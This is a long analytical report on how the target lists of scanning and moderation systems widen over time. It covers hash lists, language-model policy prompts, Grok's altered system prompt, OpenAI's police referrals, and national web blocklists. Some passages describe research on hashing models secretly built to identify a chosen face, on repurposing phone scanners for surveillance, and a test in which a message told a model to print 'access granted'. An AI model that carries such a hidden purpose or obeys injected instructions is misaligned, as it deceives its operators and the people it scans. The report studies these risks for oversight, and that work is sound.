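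The comparison with medical devices is imperfect. A device manufacturer normally proposes the changes, makes them and answers to the FDA for the results, but the manufacturer of a matching engine may have no control over the curator of its target list. Tests are also less informative, because they measure how well a system finds its targets and not whether it should be looking for them. For example, a scanner that searches for protest leaflets could pass every accuracy test.

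Approval in advance can also miss effects on other systems. Schnurr imagines a hospital in which one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and passes its score to another that monitors patients afterwards. An update to the first system, made under an approved plan, improves its estimates for elderly patients. It also changes what a given score means, so the monitoring system may perform worse even though it hasn't changed. A shared target list could cause a similar problem. An entry that works well with one company's threshold may produce many false matches at a company with a looser one.

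### Limits on the purpose of personal data

Data protection law governs the use of data rather than the product that uses it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids further use that is incompatible with them. To judge whether a new purpose is compatible, an organisation must consider how that purpose relates to the original one, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for the people concerned, and any safeguards.

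This rule can apply to a second list even when the AI Act doesn't. A messaging company that began checking its users' pictures for piracy as well as abuse would be using the same messages for another purpose. It would have to justify that use whether or not the matching engine counted as AI. The postponement of the AI Act doesn't change this, because the 2026 amendments leave data protection law in place.

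There are two large exceptions. People can consent to a new purpose, and legislation can authorise an incompatible one if the law is a necessary and proportionate way to protect certain public interests, such as the prevention of crime. A government wanting to add a category to a scanning system could therefore try to pass a law requiring the addition, though courts could still review it.

A separate directive governs police work and allows police to reuse data for another law enforcement purpose if the law authorises the reuse and it is necessary and proportionate. Under that rule, a database built for murder investigations could be reused for burglary investigations more easily than for marketing.

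Enforcement has concentrated on companies. The Future of Privacy Forum found that data protection authorities took little action against live face recognition by police before the AI Act. The notable cases concerned Clearview AI, an American company that built a face search engine from photographs on the internet. The Dutch authority rejected the argument that other people's interest in fighting crime gave the company a lawful basis for processing biometric data. Both the Dutch and Italian authorities imposed large fines.

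### Where the division between list and model fails

The matching engine limits what anyone can put on the list, though all these comparisons treat the list alone as determining what a system looks for. Hashes find only exact or close copies, so a government could use them to find a leaflet it already had but not photographs of protests in general. With a face recognition engine, the curator can add anyone whose picture they can obtain. Abelson and colleagues point out that a trained model can detect completely new images of the type it learned to recognise.

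"Bugs in Our Pockets", a 2021 paper, distinguishes two ways in which scanning on phones could grow. It argues that only policy decisions would stop scanning from spreading from abuse images to other pictures that interest governments, while spreading to voice, text or video would require a software update. A regulator who approves a scanning engine should therefore consider every list it could run, as well as the one it comes with. Replacing a narrow engine with a broad one can matter more than years of added entries, even if the list stays the same on the day of the change.

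The boundary is also less secure than it looks, because the effect of an entry depends on how the engine processes it. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (Hooda, Labunets and colleagues, 2022) examined whether somebody could secretly turn an image scanner on people's phones into a way to watch a particular place through the photographs visitors took there. Altering 5% of the hash database produced a surveillance rate of more than 40%. The study also found that the better a system was at recognising altered copies of illegal images, the more useful it was for surveillance.

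The researchers used stand-in images and did not attack a working service, and Apple had already paused the scanning system whose hash function they tested. The result still weakens the assumption that a list is safe if each entry appears to belong to the approved category.

In the opposite case, the hidden target is in the model rather than the list. In *Deep Perceptual Hashing Algorithms with Hidden Dual Purpose*, Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023) built a hashing model that detected copies of known images as well as an ordinary one did, but also identified one chosen person's face 67% of the time. Someone checking the pictures behind the list would not have found that person. The study assumes that the model's supplier is dishonest, and there is no indication that any company has deployed such a model.

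Both studies were part of the debate that followed Apple's 2021 proposal and tested the hash functions of that period. In later experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, object-search models could also pick out people, which suggests that the problem can arise even with an honest supplier.

Inspecting the list would not reveal either kind of extra ability, so somebody also has to test the engine and retest it whenever the supplier replaces it. European law does not clearly require this for the scanners that Hooda, Jain and their colleagues had in mind. The AI Act handles a new hashing model, which is a change to the software, better than it handles a change to a list. But the Act requires a new assessment only for high-risk systems, and a messaging app's image scanner is not one of them.

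## When the list is a written policy read by a language model

Hash lists and face watchlists require a picture of each target. A language model that reads a written policy needs only a description, so it can search for almost any topic.

The target list in this kind of system is a policy prompt. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Spotify, describes how policy prompts shorten the process of building a moderation system. Normally, policy specialists write guidelines, annotators use them to label examples, and engineers train a classifier on the labels. With a policy prompt, the guidelines go directly to a language model.

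### How the classifier works

OpenAI released two models of this type in October 2025 under the name gpt-oss-safeguard, and anyone can download and run them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains the procedure:

1. The operator writes a policy in ordinary language.
2. The model receives the policy together with the content to check, such as a message or a whole conversation.
3. The model writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict.
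4. The operator decides what to do with the verdict, if anything.

An ordinary safety classifier infers its rule from thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe, without being given the policy itself. The new models read the policy each time they classify a message, so adding a sentence to it can create a new target from the next message on. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could use them to find posts about cheating, and a review site to find fake reviews. It says they can also label content for purposes other than safety.

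This flexibility comes from how OpenAI trained an earlier internal tool, Safety Reasoner. OpenAI rewarded the tool for matching experts' judgments about whether content broke a given policy. The tool learned to apply policies in general, so OpenAI can now change its rules faster than it could retrain a classifier.

Reading a policy for every message is slow and expensive. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content, and Safety Reasoner examines only what they select. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some product launches. The first stage makes repurposing a little harder, because a new clause about politics would catch very little if the classifiers passed on only messages about biology. But an operator could remove that stage once models became cheap enough to run on everything.

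### How accurate it is

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the new models with others. In one test, each model received several policies at once and scored a point only if it applied all of them correctly. The other test used moderation examples OpenAI published in 2022. Its measure, F1, combines the share of flagged items that broke the rules with the share of violations the model found.

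| Model | All policies correct | F1 on the 2022 examples |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% |

The first column understates how accurate the models are on a single policy, because a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would get all five right only 47% of the time. Newer models would probably score higher on both tests. Even so, OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so an operator that chooses a written policy may be giving up some accuracy for the ability to change it.

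### How one clause changes the target

Suppose a messaging service uses the following policy to find fraud:

> Flag any message that uses false claims to get money from the recipient.

During an election campaign, somebody at the company adds a clause:

> Flag any message that uses false claims to get money from the recipient, or misleading claims about public bodies to win the recipient's support.

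A model that followed each version faithfully would treat four messages like this:

| Message | Original policy | With the added clause |
|---|---|---|
| "Your parcel is waiting. Pay the £2 fee here." (There is no parcel.) | Flag | Flag |
| "Are you free for lunch on Tuesday?" | Pass | Pass |
| "The council is lying about the hospital. March with us on Saturday." | Pass | Flag if the model classes the claim as misleading |
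| "The minister buried the safety report. Give £10 to our campaign." | Flag if the model classes the claim as false | Flag if the model classes the claim as false or misleading |

This is a category expansion. The company still has a "fraud filter" running the same model and software, but the filter now examines political speech. Nobody had to see a political message before adding the clause.

The last message shows that the original policy already covered some political messages, because a campaign appeal can contain a false claim and ask for money. The added clause covers more, partly because a true statement can be misleading if it leaves something out. Replacing "false" with "misleading" in the original sentence would also have widened the filter.

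### Why written policies are easy to widen

Collecting examples used to slow category expansion and give people a chance to object. Annotators who had to label political messages as fraud might have asked why. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) point out in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that a careful operator still needs time to write, evaluate and trial a new prompt. But an operator can skip those steps, whereas nobody could train a classifier without collecting examples.

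Vague wording can also widen the target without any edit. Each entry on a hash list refers to a particular file, but a word such as "harmful", "extremist" or "misleading" covers whatever its reader thinks it covers. Human annotators can test a draft policy on invented cases and report the ones that confuse them, while a language model normally just returns a verdict. Palla and colleagues worry about an effect in the opposite direction, where companies start choosing rules that models can apply easily over rules that suit their users.

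The verdicts can change even if nobody edits the policy, because the operator may replace the model that reads it. In OpenAI's test with several policies, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 13.8 percentage points higher than the model OpenAI built it from, so the two models must have given different verdicts on at least 13.8% of the test items, although they read the same policies. The change was an improvement in that test, but swapping models could also cause a rule against threats to start catching angry complaints.

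A change of this sort does not fit neatly into any of the five kinds, because the text of the list stays the same, but its effect may still be a category expansion. Operators that download an open model can keep one version for as long as they like. Those that rent access depend on the supplier, which may replace the model or add instructions that take priority over the operator's policy.

Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, reviewed 287 papers on the standing instructions that developers give to language models. The papers contradict one another about how reliably these instructions work, and several report effects that do not carry over from one model to another. The review also warns of "function creep" in the use of prompts. An organisation with a prompt that seems to solve one problem may be tempted to use prompts for other problems without evidence that they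 work there.

Current rules do little about this. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, developers of the most advanced models should give evaluators the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions for every conversation. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh note that the code does not require version numbers, change logs or a new evaluation when the prompt changes.

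### How much the wording matters

Palla and colleagues measured how a policy's presentation affects a language model's verdicts. Working with moderators from a music platform, they assembled 2,115 requests that users had typed to create playlists, and labelled each as acceptable or as breaking a particular rule. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, several versions of the same policies and ran each version five times. One version had different punctuation, one used bullet points and sections, and others were shorter, wordier or easier for human annotators to read.

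The version with bullet points and sections was the most accurate, and the wordy version was the least accurate. The version with altered punctuation averaged 78.90% accuracy and the concise version 78.97%, a difference that chance could easily explain. But these two versions led to different verdicts on some requests, and their accuracy varied by category.

Two versions of a policy can therefore be equally accurate in a test and still flag different people. If each version misjudges 21% of requests, they could in theory disagree on as many as 42%, because their mistakes might not overlap. An operator that checked only overall accuracy after an edit could miss a large change in who is flagged.

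The researchers also added facts and examples to the policies step by step, as a company might over several years. Average accuracy rose, though not evenly across categories. This is consistent with the poor result for the wordy version, because extra information can help a model where extra words alone do not. The experiment used short texts from one platform and a model that is now old, so the exact figures probably do not apply to current systems. Still, the results show why an operator should test even an edit that seems to leave the meaning unchanged.

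The model's written reasons are of limited use for finding such problems. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy it was given. A moderator or judge who read only the reasons might conclude that the model had applied a rule that is not in the policy, or that it had followed the policy when it had not.

Messages can also contain instructions to the model. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user's message told the model to print "access granted" against its standing instructions. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model kept to its standing instructions 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%. OpenAI tested the models as chatbots, a use it advises against, so the figures do not measure how often instructions in a message could change a monitor's verdict. They do suggest that the policy is not always the only text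 that controls the result.

### Grok's changed instructions

xAI's Grok is a chatbot rather than a monitor. It has no target list, so the five kinds of change do not apply to it directly. But its system prompt works in much the same way as a policy prompt, and the incidents of 2025 show how a change to a few lines of text can get past a company's checks.

Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) includes a statement in which xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt on the social network X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The chatbot then kept talking about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI did not name the person but said they had bypassed its review process for prompt changes.

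xAI promised to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, to set up a team that would watch for incidents around the clock, and to publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources.

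According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI had to undo further prompt changes even after it began publishing the prompts. Publication lets outsiders examine an edit, but it does not ensure that the edit is good, and people may not read it until something has gone wrong.

An equivalent edit to a monitor would be a category expansion if the operator had approved it, or secret abuse if an employee had bypassed the rules, as xAI says happened in May. It would probably be harder to discover than the edit to Grok, because a monitor's verdicts normally go only to its operator. Grok's answers appeared publicly on X, where thousands of people could see that something was wrong.

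### A prompt for monitoring Chinese public opinion

A leak in 2025 revealed a prompt written for monitoring from the start. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found the data on an unsecured server linked to Baidu, a Chinese search and AI company. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) puts the data at 300 gigabytes, with 133,000 pieces of content and prompts.

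China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) describes a prompt that was used with every article, most of them from 2024. It instructed a language model to act as an annotator for "public sentiment management" and sort the article into one of 38 categories. The categories included culture and sports, but the prompt gave the highest priority to military information, social developments and current affairs. Its description of social developments included "social problems, livelihood contradictions, emergencies", which is broad enough to cover most bad news. The only specific example in the 38 categories was Taiwan's political situation.

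Researchers at the China Media Project pasted the prompt and an article into Baidu's chatbot, which returned a category in a format that other software could read. They could not confirm that Baidu had created the dataset, or establish whether a company or a regulator had chosen the categories. The prompt sorted articles by subject, so a state media announcement could fall into the same category as a complaint about the police. It is not known what happened to articles after they were sorted.

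This is probably not mission creep, because China has had an industry that monitors online opinion since about 2008, and political topics were part of its purpose from the start. Without an earlier version of the prompt, nobody can tell whether categories were added. If the model made it possible to check every article, where human staff had checked only a sample, the closest of the five kinds would be scanning more people or data.

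The case does show how easily such a system could change. The model was already sorting articles about sport, so one edit could give sport the highest priority. That would be a change of use because the same articles would then be treated differently. However, Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a Chinese censorship system in which AI tools flag material but human reviewers still make the final judgments, partly because Chinese internet users rely on slang and coded language that software often misreads.

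### When OpenAI calls the police

OpenAI's rules for reporting ChatGPT users to the police have changed in public, so they are easier to track than most. The company checks conversations with classifiers, reasoning models, hashes and blocklists. Trained staff review what these systems flag and decide whether to contact the police. People therefore apply the written policy, although language models help choose which conversations they see.

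| Date | OpenAI's stated position |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | It may refer cases involving "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", but does not currently refer self-harm |
| February 2026 | The criteria are "more flexible", because a user may not discuss the target, means and timing of planned violence |
| April 2026 | It notifies the police of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" |

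The first criterion appeared in OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a long post mainly about users in mental distress. Al-Sibai, a journalist at Futurism, described the passage as buried in the middle and reported an angry reaction. OpenAI was considering referrals before it published the post. In June 2025 its automated system flagged a user in Canada, and reviewers banned the account but decided the case did not meet the threshold for telling the police.

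More than seven months later, that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Global News reported. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the company had loosened its criteria with advice from experts on mental health, behaviour and policing. She said OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. She also promised that the company would periodically review the thresholds its automated systems use to detect possible violence.

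The same conversation that led to a ban in June 2025 would now lead to a police referral, which is a change of use. The argument for the change is strong given what happened at Tumbler Ridge, and preventing violence was already one of the monitoring system's purposes. But looser criteria will also catch more people who were never going to hurt anyone, such as novelists and people venting their anger, and a police visit can do far more damage than a closed account.

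Whether the change counts as mission creep depends on how much scrutiny it received. The criteria had already changed by the time of the letter, so the public debate came afterwards. The published wording also leaves some doubt about how far the change went. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) uses "harm" where the 2025 wording was "serious physical harm", but it reserves in-depth investigation for cases of potentially serious harm, so the practice may not have widened. Investigators assess the risk using "structured criteria", which the post does not list.

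Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports the first indication of how many referrals the company makes, and notes that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison. Without one, outsiders cannot tell how much difference the new criteria made. The company plans to publish a regular safety report from early 2027, which could help if it includes the number of referrals and their outcomes.

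Other consequences have also changed. OpenAI now alerts parents when its system and reviewers find possible signs of acute distress in a teenager's conversations. The alert leaves out the conversation and goes out only for accounts that a family has linked, but it sends information to a new recipient. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports another round of rules in October, which limit what ChatGPT tells teenagers about weapons. OpenAI can now also end conversations that fixate on violence. Ending a conversation is another change of use if a monitor makes the decision, while the limits on weapons information mainly concern what the chatbot may answer.

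### Safeguards against new cryptographic attacks

A new danger can give a company a good reason to add a category. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports that the two companies' unreleased models found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies withheld the methods and said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

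If those safeguards include monitoring what users ask, the change is best described as category expansion. A rule against breaking into computers does not obviously cover mathematical research, and extending it to that research would affect different people, though a company might say that attacks on cryptography are a form of the hacking its rules already covered. The companies did at least announce the change at once and give their reason.

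Writing the rule would be difficult, because legitimate researchers also develop attacks. Designers of a new cipher try to break it before anyone relies on it, and students learn by attacking weak ones. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how the company's researchers used an AI model to find an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use. A model told to flag "help with developing new attacks on cryptography" would flag this work too. A narrower policy might name particular algorithms, but in this case publishing the list could point attackers towards the weaknesses that the companies are trying to hide.

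### The case for written policies

A written policy is easy to widen, but it is much easier for outsiders to check than a list of hashes. If the curator publishes each version, outsiders can see what changed. In the fraud example, anyone who compared the two versions would see the words "public bodies" and could ask what they had to do with fraud.

Some companies already publish part of what would be needed. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) carries an effective date, 20 November 2026, and a link to the previous version from October 2025. Readers can therefore see which rules for users have changed, though not necessarily which instructions the monitoring models receive. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) comes closer because it introduces a set of policies written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, so a parent or regulator can read the text an operator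 would give the model.

More people can also help write a policy when it is in plain language. Members of an online community or legislators can argue about a sentence without learning how a hash function works. In a 2026 paper on moderation, Neumann and colleagues support involving communities but doubt that writing a prompt is enough. They recommend that language models only assist human decisions, and that people be able to appeal, because a model cannot take responsibility for a verdict.

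If a policy is published, fraudsters could read it and adjust their messages, and some volunteer moderators may want to keep their prompts private for a similar reason. Publishing a general statement of what is forbidden seems less risky than publishing the detailed examples that often accompany it, so a curator could publish the categories and show the examples only to an auditor.

A published policy can also give false reassurance. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh describe a "compliance illusion", in which a prompt reads as though it follows a principle but the model does not follow it. The policy in use might differ from the published one, and proving which prompt is running is a separate technical problem.

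Palla and colleagues propose a "prompt genealogy" that would record every edit and the reason for it. They recognise that documenting every comma change would be a burden, but their experiment found that small changes in presentation can alter verdicts. One solution would be to save every version automatically and ask for a written reason only when the meaning changes. The record should also include the model version. An Australian government agency trialling language models for assessing procurement applications applies change controls to its models, prompts and datasets together.

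The operator could then keep a fixed set of test messages and run the filter on them after every edit and every change of model. Palla and colleagues suggest building libraries of difficult cases, such as satire and regional references. For a fraud filter, the set should include lawful political messages, because a set containing only frauds and ordinary conversation would give the same results before and after the clause was added.

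## What happened to blocklists for websites and keywords

Some blocklists have been in use for twenty years, long enough to show how their purposes change. Outsiders have mostly learned about the ones that leaked, broke something or ended up in court, so the best-documented cases may not be typical.

### Britain's child-protection filter gets a second list

BT, Britain's largest internet provider, launched Cleanfeed in 2004 to block the IWF's list of pages showing child sexual abuse. Routers divert requests to any internet address that hosts a listed page to a separate machine, which blocks a request if its full web address is on the list and lets the rest through. BT can therefore block one page without blocking every site on the same server.

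In July 2011, a group of film studios persuaded the High Court to order BT to block Newzbin2, a site that helped its members find and reassemble pirated films. The studios already had an injunction against an earlier version of the site, but according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, its operators had moved abroad and kept running it. On the day of the ruling, Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers in Cambridge, pointed out that BT could comply by using Cleanfeed, which until then had blocked only child abuse sites. The final order, reproduced in SCL's *Newzbin Block*, covered customers "to whose internet service the system known as Cleanfeed is applied" and gave BT 14 days to comply.

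This was a second list, supplied by the film studios. The IWF's own list still contained only child abuse pages. Abelson and colleagues later predicted that the same thing would happen with scanning on phones, and that copyright owners would go to court once the equipment existed.

The change received more scrutiny than most because it was public and BT opposed it. Later orders received less scrutiny. The High Court's *Cartier International AG & Ors v British Sky Broadcasting Ltd & Ors* (2014) records that internet providers stopped opposing such orders after the Newzbin2 case and negotiated only the wording. Judges granted most of them without a hearing. Film studios, record companies and football's Premier League all obtained orders.

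The orders also let copyright owners keep updating the blocklists. If a blocked site moved, the owners could send its new address to the internet providers without going back to court. The film studios hired a company that checked the sites' locations every hour. It also reported when a legitimate site had started to share a blocked address, so that providers could lift the block.

The same judgment describes the equipment that each of the five largest providers used:

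| Provider | For the IWF list | For copyright orders |
|---|---|---|
| BT | Cleanfeed | Cleanfeed, later together with a system called Nominum |
| Sky | Mohawk | Hawkeye, built for this purpose in 2011 |
| TalkTalk | Detica | A Huawei system first used for parental controls |
| Virgin | Web Blocker, then Web Blocker 2 | Web Blocker 2, after modification |
| EE | A separate system, not named | Procera |

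Sky and TalkTalk kept the child abuse blocklist on dedicated equipment. This protected the original system from mission creep, but their customers still ended up with copyright blocking. Sky spent a six-figure sum on a separate system for it, called Hawkeye, which a large company could easily afford. TalkTalk repurposed its parental controls.

The 2014 case extended blocking to trade marks. The owners of Cartier and Montblanc asked for blocks on six websites selling counterfeit watches, jewellery and pens. Parliament had passed a law allowing blocking orders for copyright but not for trade marks. The judge relied on the courts' general power to grant injunctions, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

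By the time *Cartier International AG and others v British Telecommunications Plc and another* (2018) reached the UK Supreme Court, judges had granted 17 more copyright injunctions after Newzbin2. The court considered only who should pay for carrying out blocking orders. The internet providers did not ask for the cost of buying and running their blocking systems, because they would have needed most of that equipment anyway, for example to block child abuse images. The court ruled that trade mark owners should pay the extra cost of carrying out each order.

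Cost probably limited the expansion more than any legal principle did. An unopposed copyright application cost about £14,000 per website in 2014. The trade mark owners had found about 46,000 websites selling counterfeits of their goods. Blocking them all at that price would have cost more than £640 million.

One benefit of the second list was that outsiders could test Cleanfeed safely. While Cleanfeed blocked only child abuse pages, researchers who tested it risked breaking the law. Once it also blocked Newzbin2, they could test it by trying to visit that site.

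### What the Internet Watch Foundation covers

The IWF's remit has both widened and narrowed. At one time it covered four subjects, according to an IWF statement reproduced by Melon Farmers, a website about censorship. One was child sexual abuse images anywhere in the world. The other three were limited to material hosted in Britain: criminally obscene adult content, incitement to racial hatred, and drawings or computer-generated images of child sexual abuse, which the statement announced as an extension of the remit.

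The Internet Watch Foundation's blocklist covered less than its remit. The foundation (2013) said it could ask British hosting companies to remove obscene adult content but had no role in blocking it. The public had sent it 3,320 reports of such material the year before, none of it hosted in Britain.

Ken Macdonald, a former chief prosecutor, reviewed the work of the IWF, a charity, and suggested that it stop handling adult content altogether. Horten (2014), in *Adult content takedowns need judicial ruling, says former public prosecutor*, quotes his warning about a privately funded body "censoring" without a judge's prior approval. The IWF no longer handles adult content, and a police website took over reports of racial hatred in 2011.

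Drawings and other non-photographic images of child sexual abuse are illegal in Britain but in few other countries. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) puts those hosted abroad on a separate list, so that each company can decide whether to use it. Most have declined this expansion into a new category. At the end of 2024 the list had 380 addresses, and only 38 of the IWF's 206 members took it, according to its *Non-photographic child sexual abuse*.

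Realistic AI-generated images go on the main lists. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports 4,586 of them in 2025 and explains that British law treats a picture like a photograph if it is indistinguishable from one. The main list has therefore covered the same legal category for more than twenty years, although it no longer contains only records of real abuse.

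Even an unchanged category can produce disputed entries. In December 2008 the IWF listed a Wikipedia page that showed a 1976 rock album cover picturing a naked girl. Several providers sent all their customers' Wikipedia traffic through a few filtering machines, which made thousands of readers look like the same visitor and stopped many of them from editing. The IWF removed the page from its list within days.

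### Australia's secret list and accidental blocks

Australia's communications regulator kept a secret list of prohibited web pages, which it gave to makers of optional home filters. The government wanted to require every internet provider to block the listed pages. This would have changed the list from one that families could choose to apply into one that applied to everyone.

In March 2009 WikiLeaks published what it said was the regulator's list, with about 2,400 addresses. They included poker sites, pages about euthanasia and the website of a Queensland dentist, as well as child abuse material. The communications minister denied that it was the official list but acknowledged that the two shared some entries.

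Many of the surprising entries may have been within the rules, since the regulator's powers also covered some adult material. The leak mattered because supporters had presented compulsory filtering mainly as a way to stop child abuse images. The dentist's entry, by contrast, was out of date. Hackers had once taken over the site, and it stayed on the list after it was recovered.

The government gave up its compulsory filter in November 2012. It relied instead on section 313 of the Telecommunications Act, which requires telecoms companies to give officials reasonable help in enforcing the law. Police could use that section to ask providers to block a much narrower Interpol list of child abuse sites.

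Section 313 does not mention websites, and other agencies could also use it. In 2013 the companies regulator asked providers to block an internet address used by a suspected investment fraud. About 1,200 unrelated sites shared the address. One belonged to Melbourne Free University, a community education group, whose members had trouble finding out who had blocked the site and why.

The regulator then disclosed an earlier request that had affected about 250,000 sites, though it said more than 99% of them had no substantial content. Its staff had not known that one internet address could host many websites. The damage to other sites was a mistake, but the fraud blocking added a second list under a power already used for child protection. In 2015, a parliamentary committee recommended that agencies keep the power but follow common guidelines.

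### Russia's growing register

Russia passed a law in July 2012 creating a national register of banned web pages, which began operating that November. The initial categories were child pornography, instructions for making or obtaining drugs, and information about methods of suicide. Courts could also add material they had banned.

The first problem was again a shared IP address. In December 2012 Vladimir Kharitonov found that providers had blocked his site about electronic publishing because a collection of cannabis-themed stories had the same address.

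The grounds for blocking soon expanded. Rules on pirated films took effect in 2013. From February 2014 the Prosecutor General could order sites blocked without going to court if they called for riots, "extremist" activity or unauthorised protests. The following month the authorities blocked three opposition news sites, Grani.ru, Kasparov.ru and Ej.ru. Legislators later added false news and "disrespect" for the state. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, they banned what the government called false information about the army. Another law that year banned "propaganda" about same-sex relationships.

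Russia enacted these changes openly, and critics noticed them from the start. Russian-language Wikipedia closed for a day in July 2012 to protest the original bill. Publicity did little to stop the expansion because the people who controlled the list also controlled the legislature.

In June 2020 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of Kharitonov and the owners of the opposition sites. The judgments did not stop further blocking, and Russia ceased to be bound by the European Convention on Human Rights in 2022. A 2019 law had already required providers to install state-controlled filtering equipment in their networks, so the authorities no longer had to rely on each company to apply the list.

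### Italy's Piracy Shield

Italy launched Piracy Shield in February 2024 to stop illegal broadcasts of live sport. Rights holders submit the addresses of pirate streams, and internet providers must block them within 30 minutes. A football match lasts about two hours, so a block that took a day would be useless. But the deadline leaves little time to discover that an address belongs to somebody else.

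The system has expanded in two ways. The first was a category expansion in 2025, when the communications regulator, AGCOM, extended the system to other material, including first showings of films and entertainment programmes. AGCOM also applied it to more intermediaries. Il Sole 24 Ore lists virtual private networks, search engines and public DNS services, which translate website names into internet addresses. This second change resembles scanning more people or data, because the same list now affects users whose own internet provider does not apply it.

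By early 2026 Piracy Shield had disabled more than 65,000 domain names and about 14,000 internet addresses. Those totals don't show how many blocks were wrong. In October 2024 the system blocked part of Google Drive for several hours. Cloudflare's *Standing up for the open Internet* emphasises a September 2025 report by University of Twente researchers that the system had affected hundreds of legitimate websites, some for months at a time.

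AGCOM fined Cloudflare, an American company that carries traffic for millions of websites, €14.2 million for failing to apply the blocks to its public DNS service. TorrentFreak's *Italy Fines Cloudflare €14 Million for Refusing to Block Pirate Sites* reports that AGCOM rejected the company's argument that filtering would be impossible without slowing the service for everyone. Piracy Monitor's *Italy* notes that one commissioner, Elisa Giomi, voted against the fine and defended her vote in public. Cloudflare appealed in 2026.

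Piracy Shield would have wrongly blocked some sites even if it had covered only football, but expansion makes each wrongful block more serious. When only Italian internet providers applied the list, the owner of a wrongly blocked site could still reach customers who used an outside DNS service. Once those services apply the list too, customers have fewer ways to reach the site.

### Green Dam's political keywords

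In May 2009 the Chinese government told manufacturers to include a program called Green Dam with every new personal computer sold from 1 July. Its stated purpose was to protect children from harmful material. OpenNet Initiative's *China's Green Dam* cites Jinhui, the program's maker, as saying that the blacklist focused mainly on pornography and that the company had no reason to add other subjects.

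The program's files contradicted this. In *Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System*, Wolchok, Yao and Halderman (2009) decrypted the word lists and found political phrases alongside obscenities. One unencrypted file, apparently another word list, was called "FalunWord.lib", after Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. openDemocracy reported about 2,000 terms related to pornography and 6,000 political ones.

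Parents could easily have missed the political filter. The settings offered categories such as pornography, violent games and illegal drugs, but this filter was controlled by a separate box labelled "language processing", which was on by default. If somebody typed the address of a Falun Gong website into Notepad, a simple text editor, the program closed Notepad.

Green Dam's political terms were on an undisclosed second list that was already in the first version researchers examined, so they were not added gradually. When the OpenNet Initiative tested a June 2009 update, searches for "sex" returned unblocked results, while political and religious filtering still worked. The update had left the program useful only for political and religious censorship, probably by mistake.

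The likely cause was a copyright problem. The Michigan researchers had reported that some of Green Dam's blacklists came from CyberSitter, an American filtering program. The update disabled those lists, which seems to have removed much of the pornography filter. Removing entries could therefore change Green Dam's purpose, even if nobody had decided to make it more political.

The same update blocked a website that explained how to reset Green Dam's password. With this small category expansion, the curator used the list to protect the filter itself. Users received no notice of what an update changed. Wolchok and colleagues found that an attacker could impersonate the update server and take control of a user's computer. After intense criticism, the government postponed its requirement the day before it was due to begin, and later said home users would not have to install the program.

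### Apple's engraving filter

Apple lets customers have a short message engraved on products such as iPads, and its website rejects messages that contain forbidden words. Apple keeps the list of these words on a server, so researchers had to discover it by trial and error, whereas Green Dam's lists were on the user's computer, where researchers could read them in full.

For *Engrave Danger* (2021), Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, collected 505,902 keywords that Chinese apps and open-source projects had censored. It submitted each one to Apple's website as engraving text in six regions. When Apple rejected the text, the researchers removed characters one at a time to isolate the forbidden word. They found 1,105 filtering rules, though there may be others that their test words did not trigger.

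Citizen Lab found that Apple's rules in the United States, Canada and Japan covered subjects such as obscenity and racial slurs, with no political censorship. In mainland China, the rules included 458 political keywords. Apple also applied 174 of these in Hong Kong, including "freedom of the press" and the name of the artist Ai Weiwei, and 29 in Taiwan, including "Chairman Mao". Citizen Lab knew of no law requiring political filtering in Taiwan.

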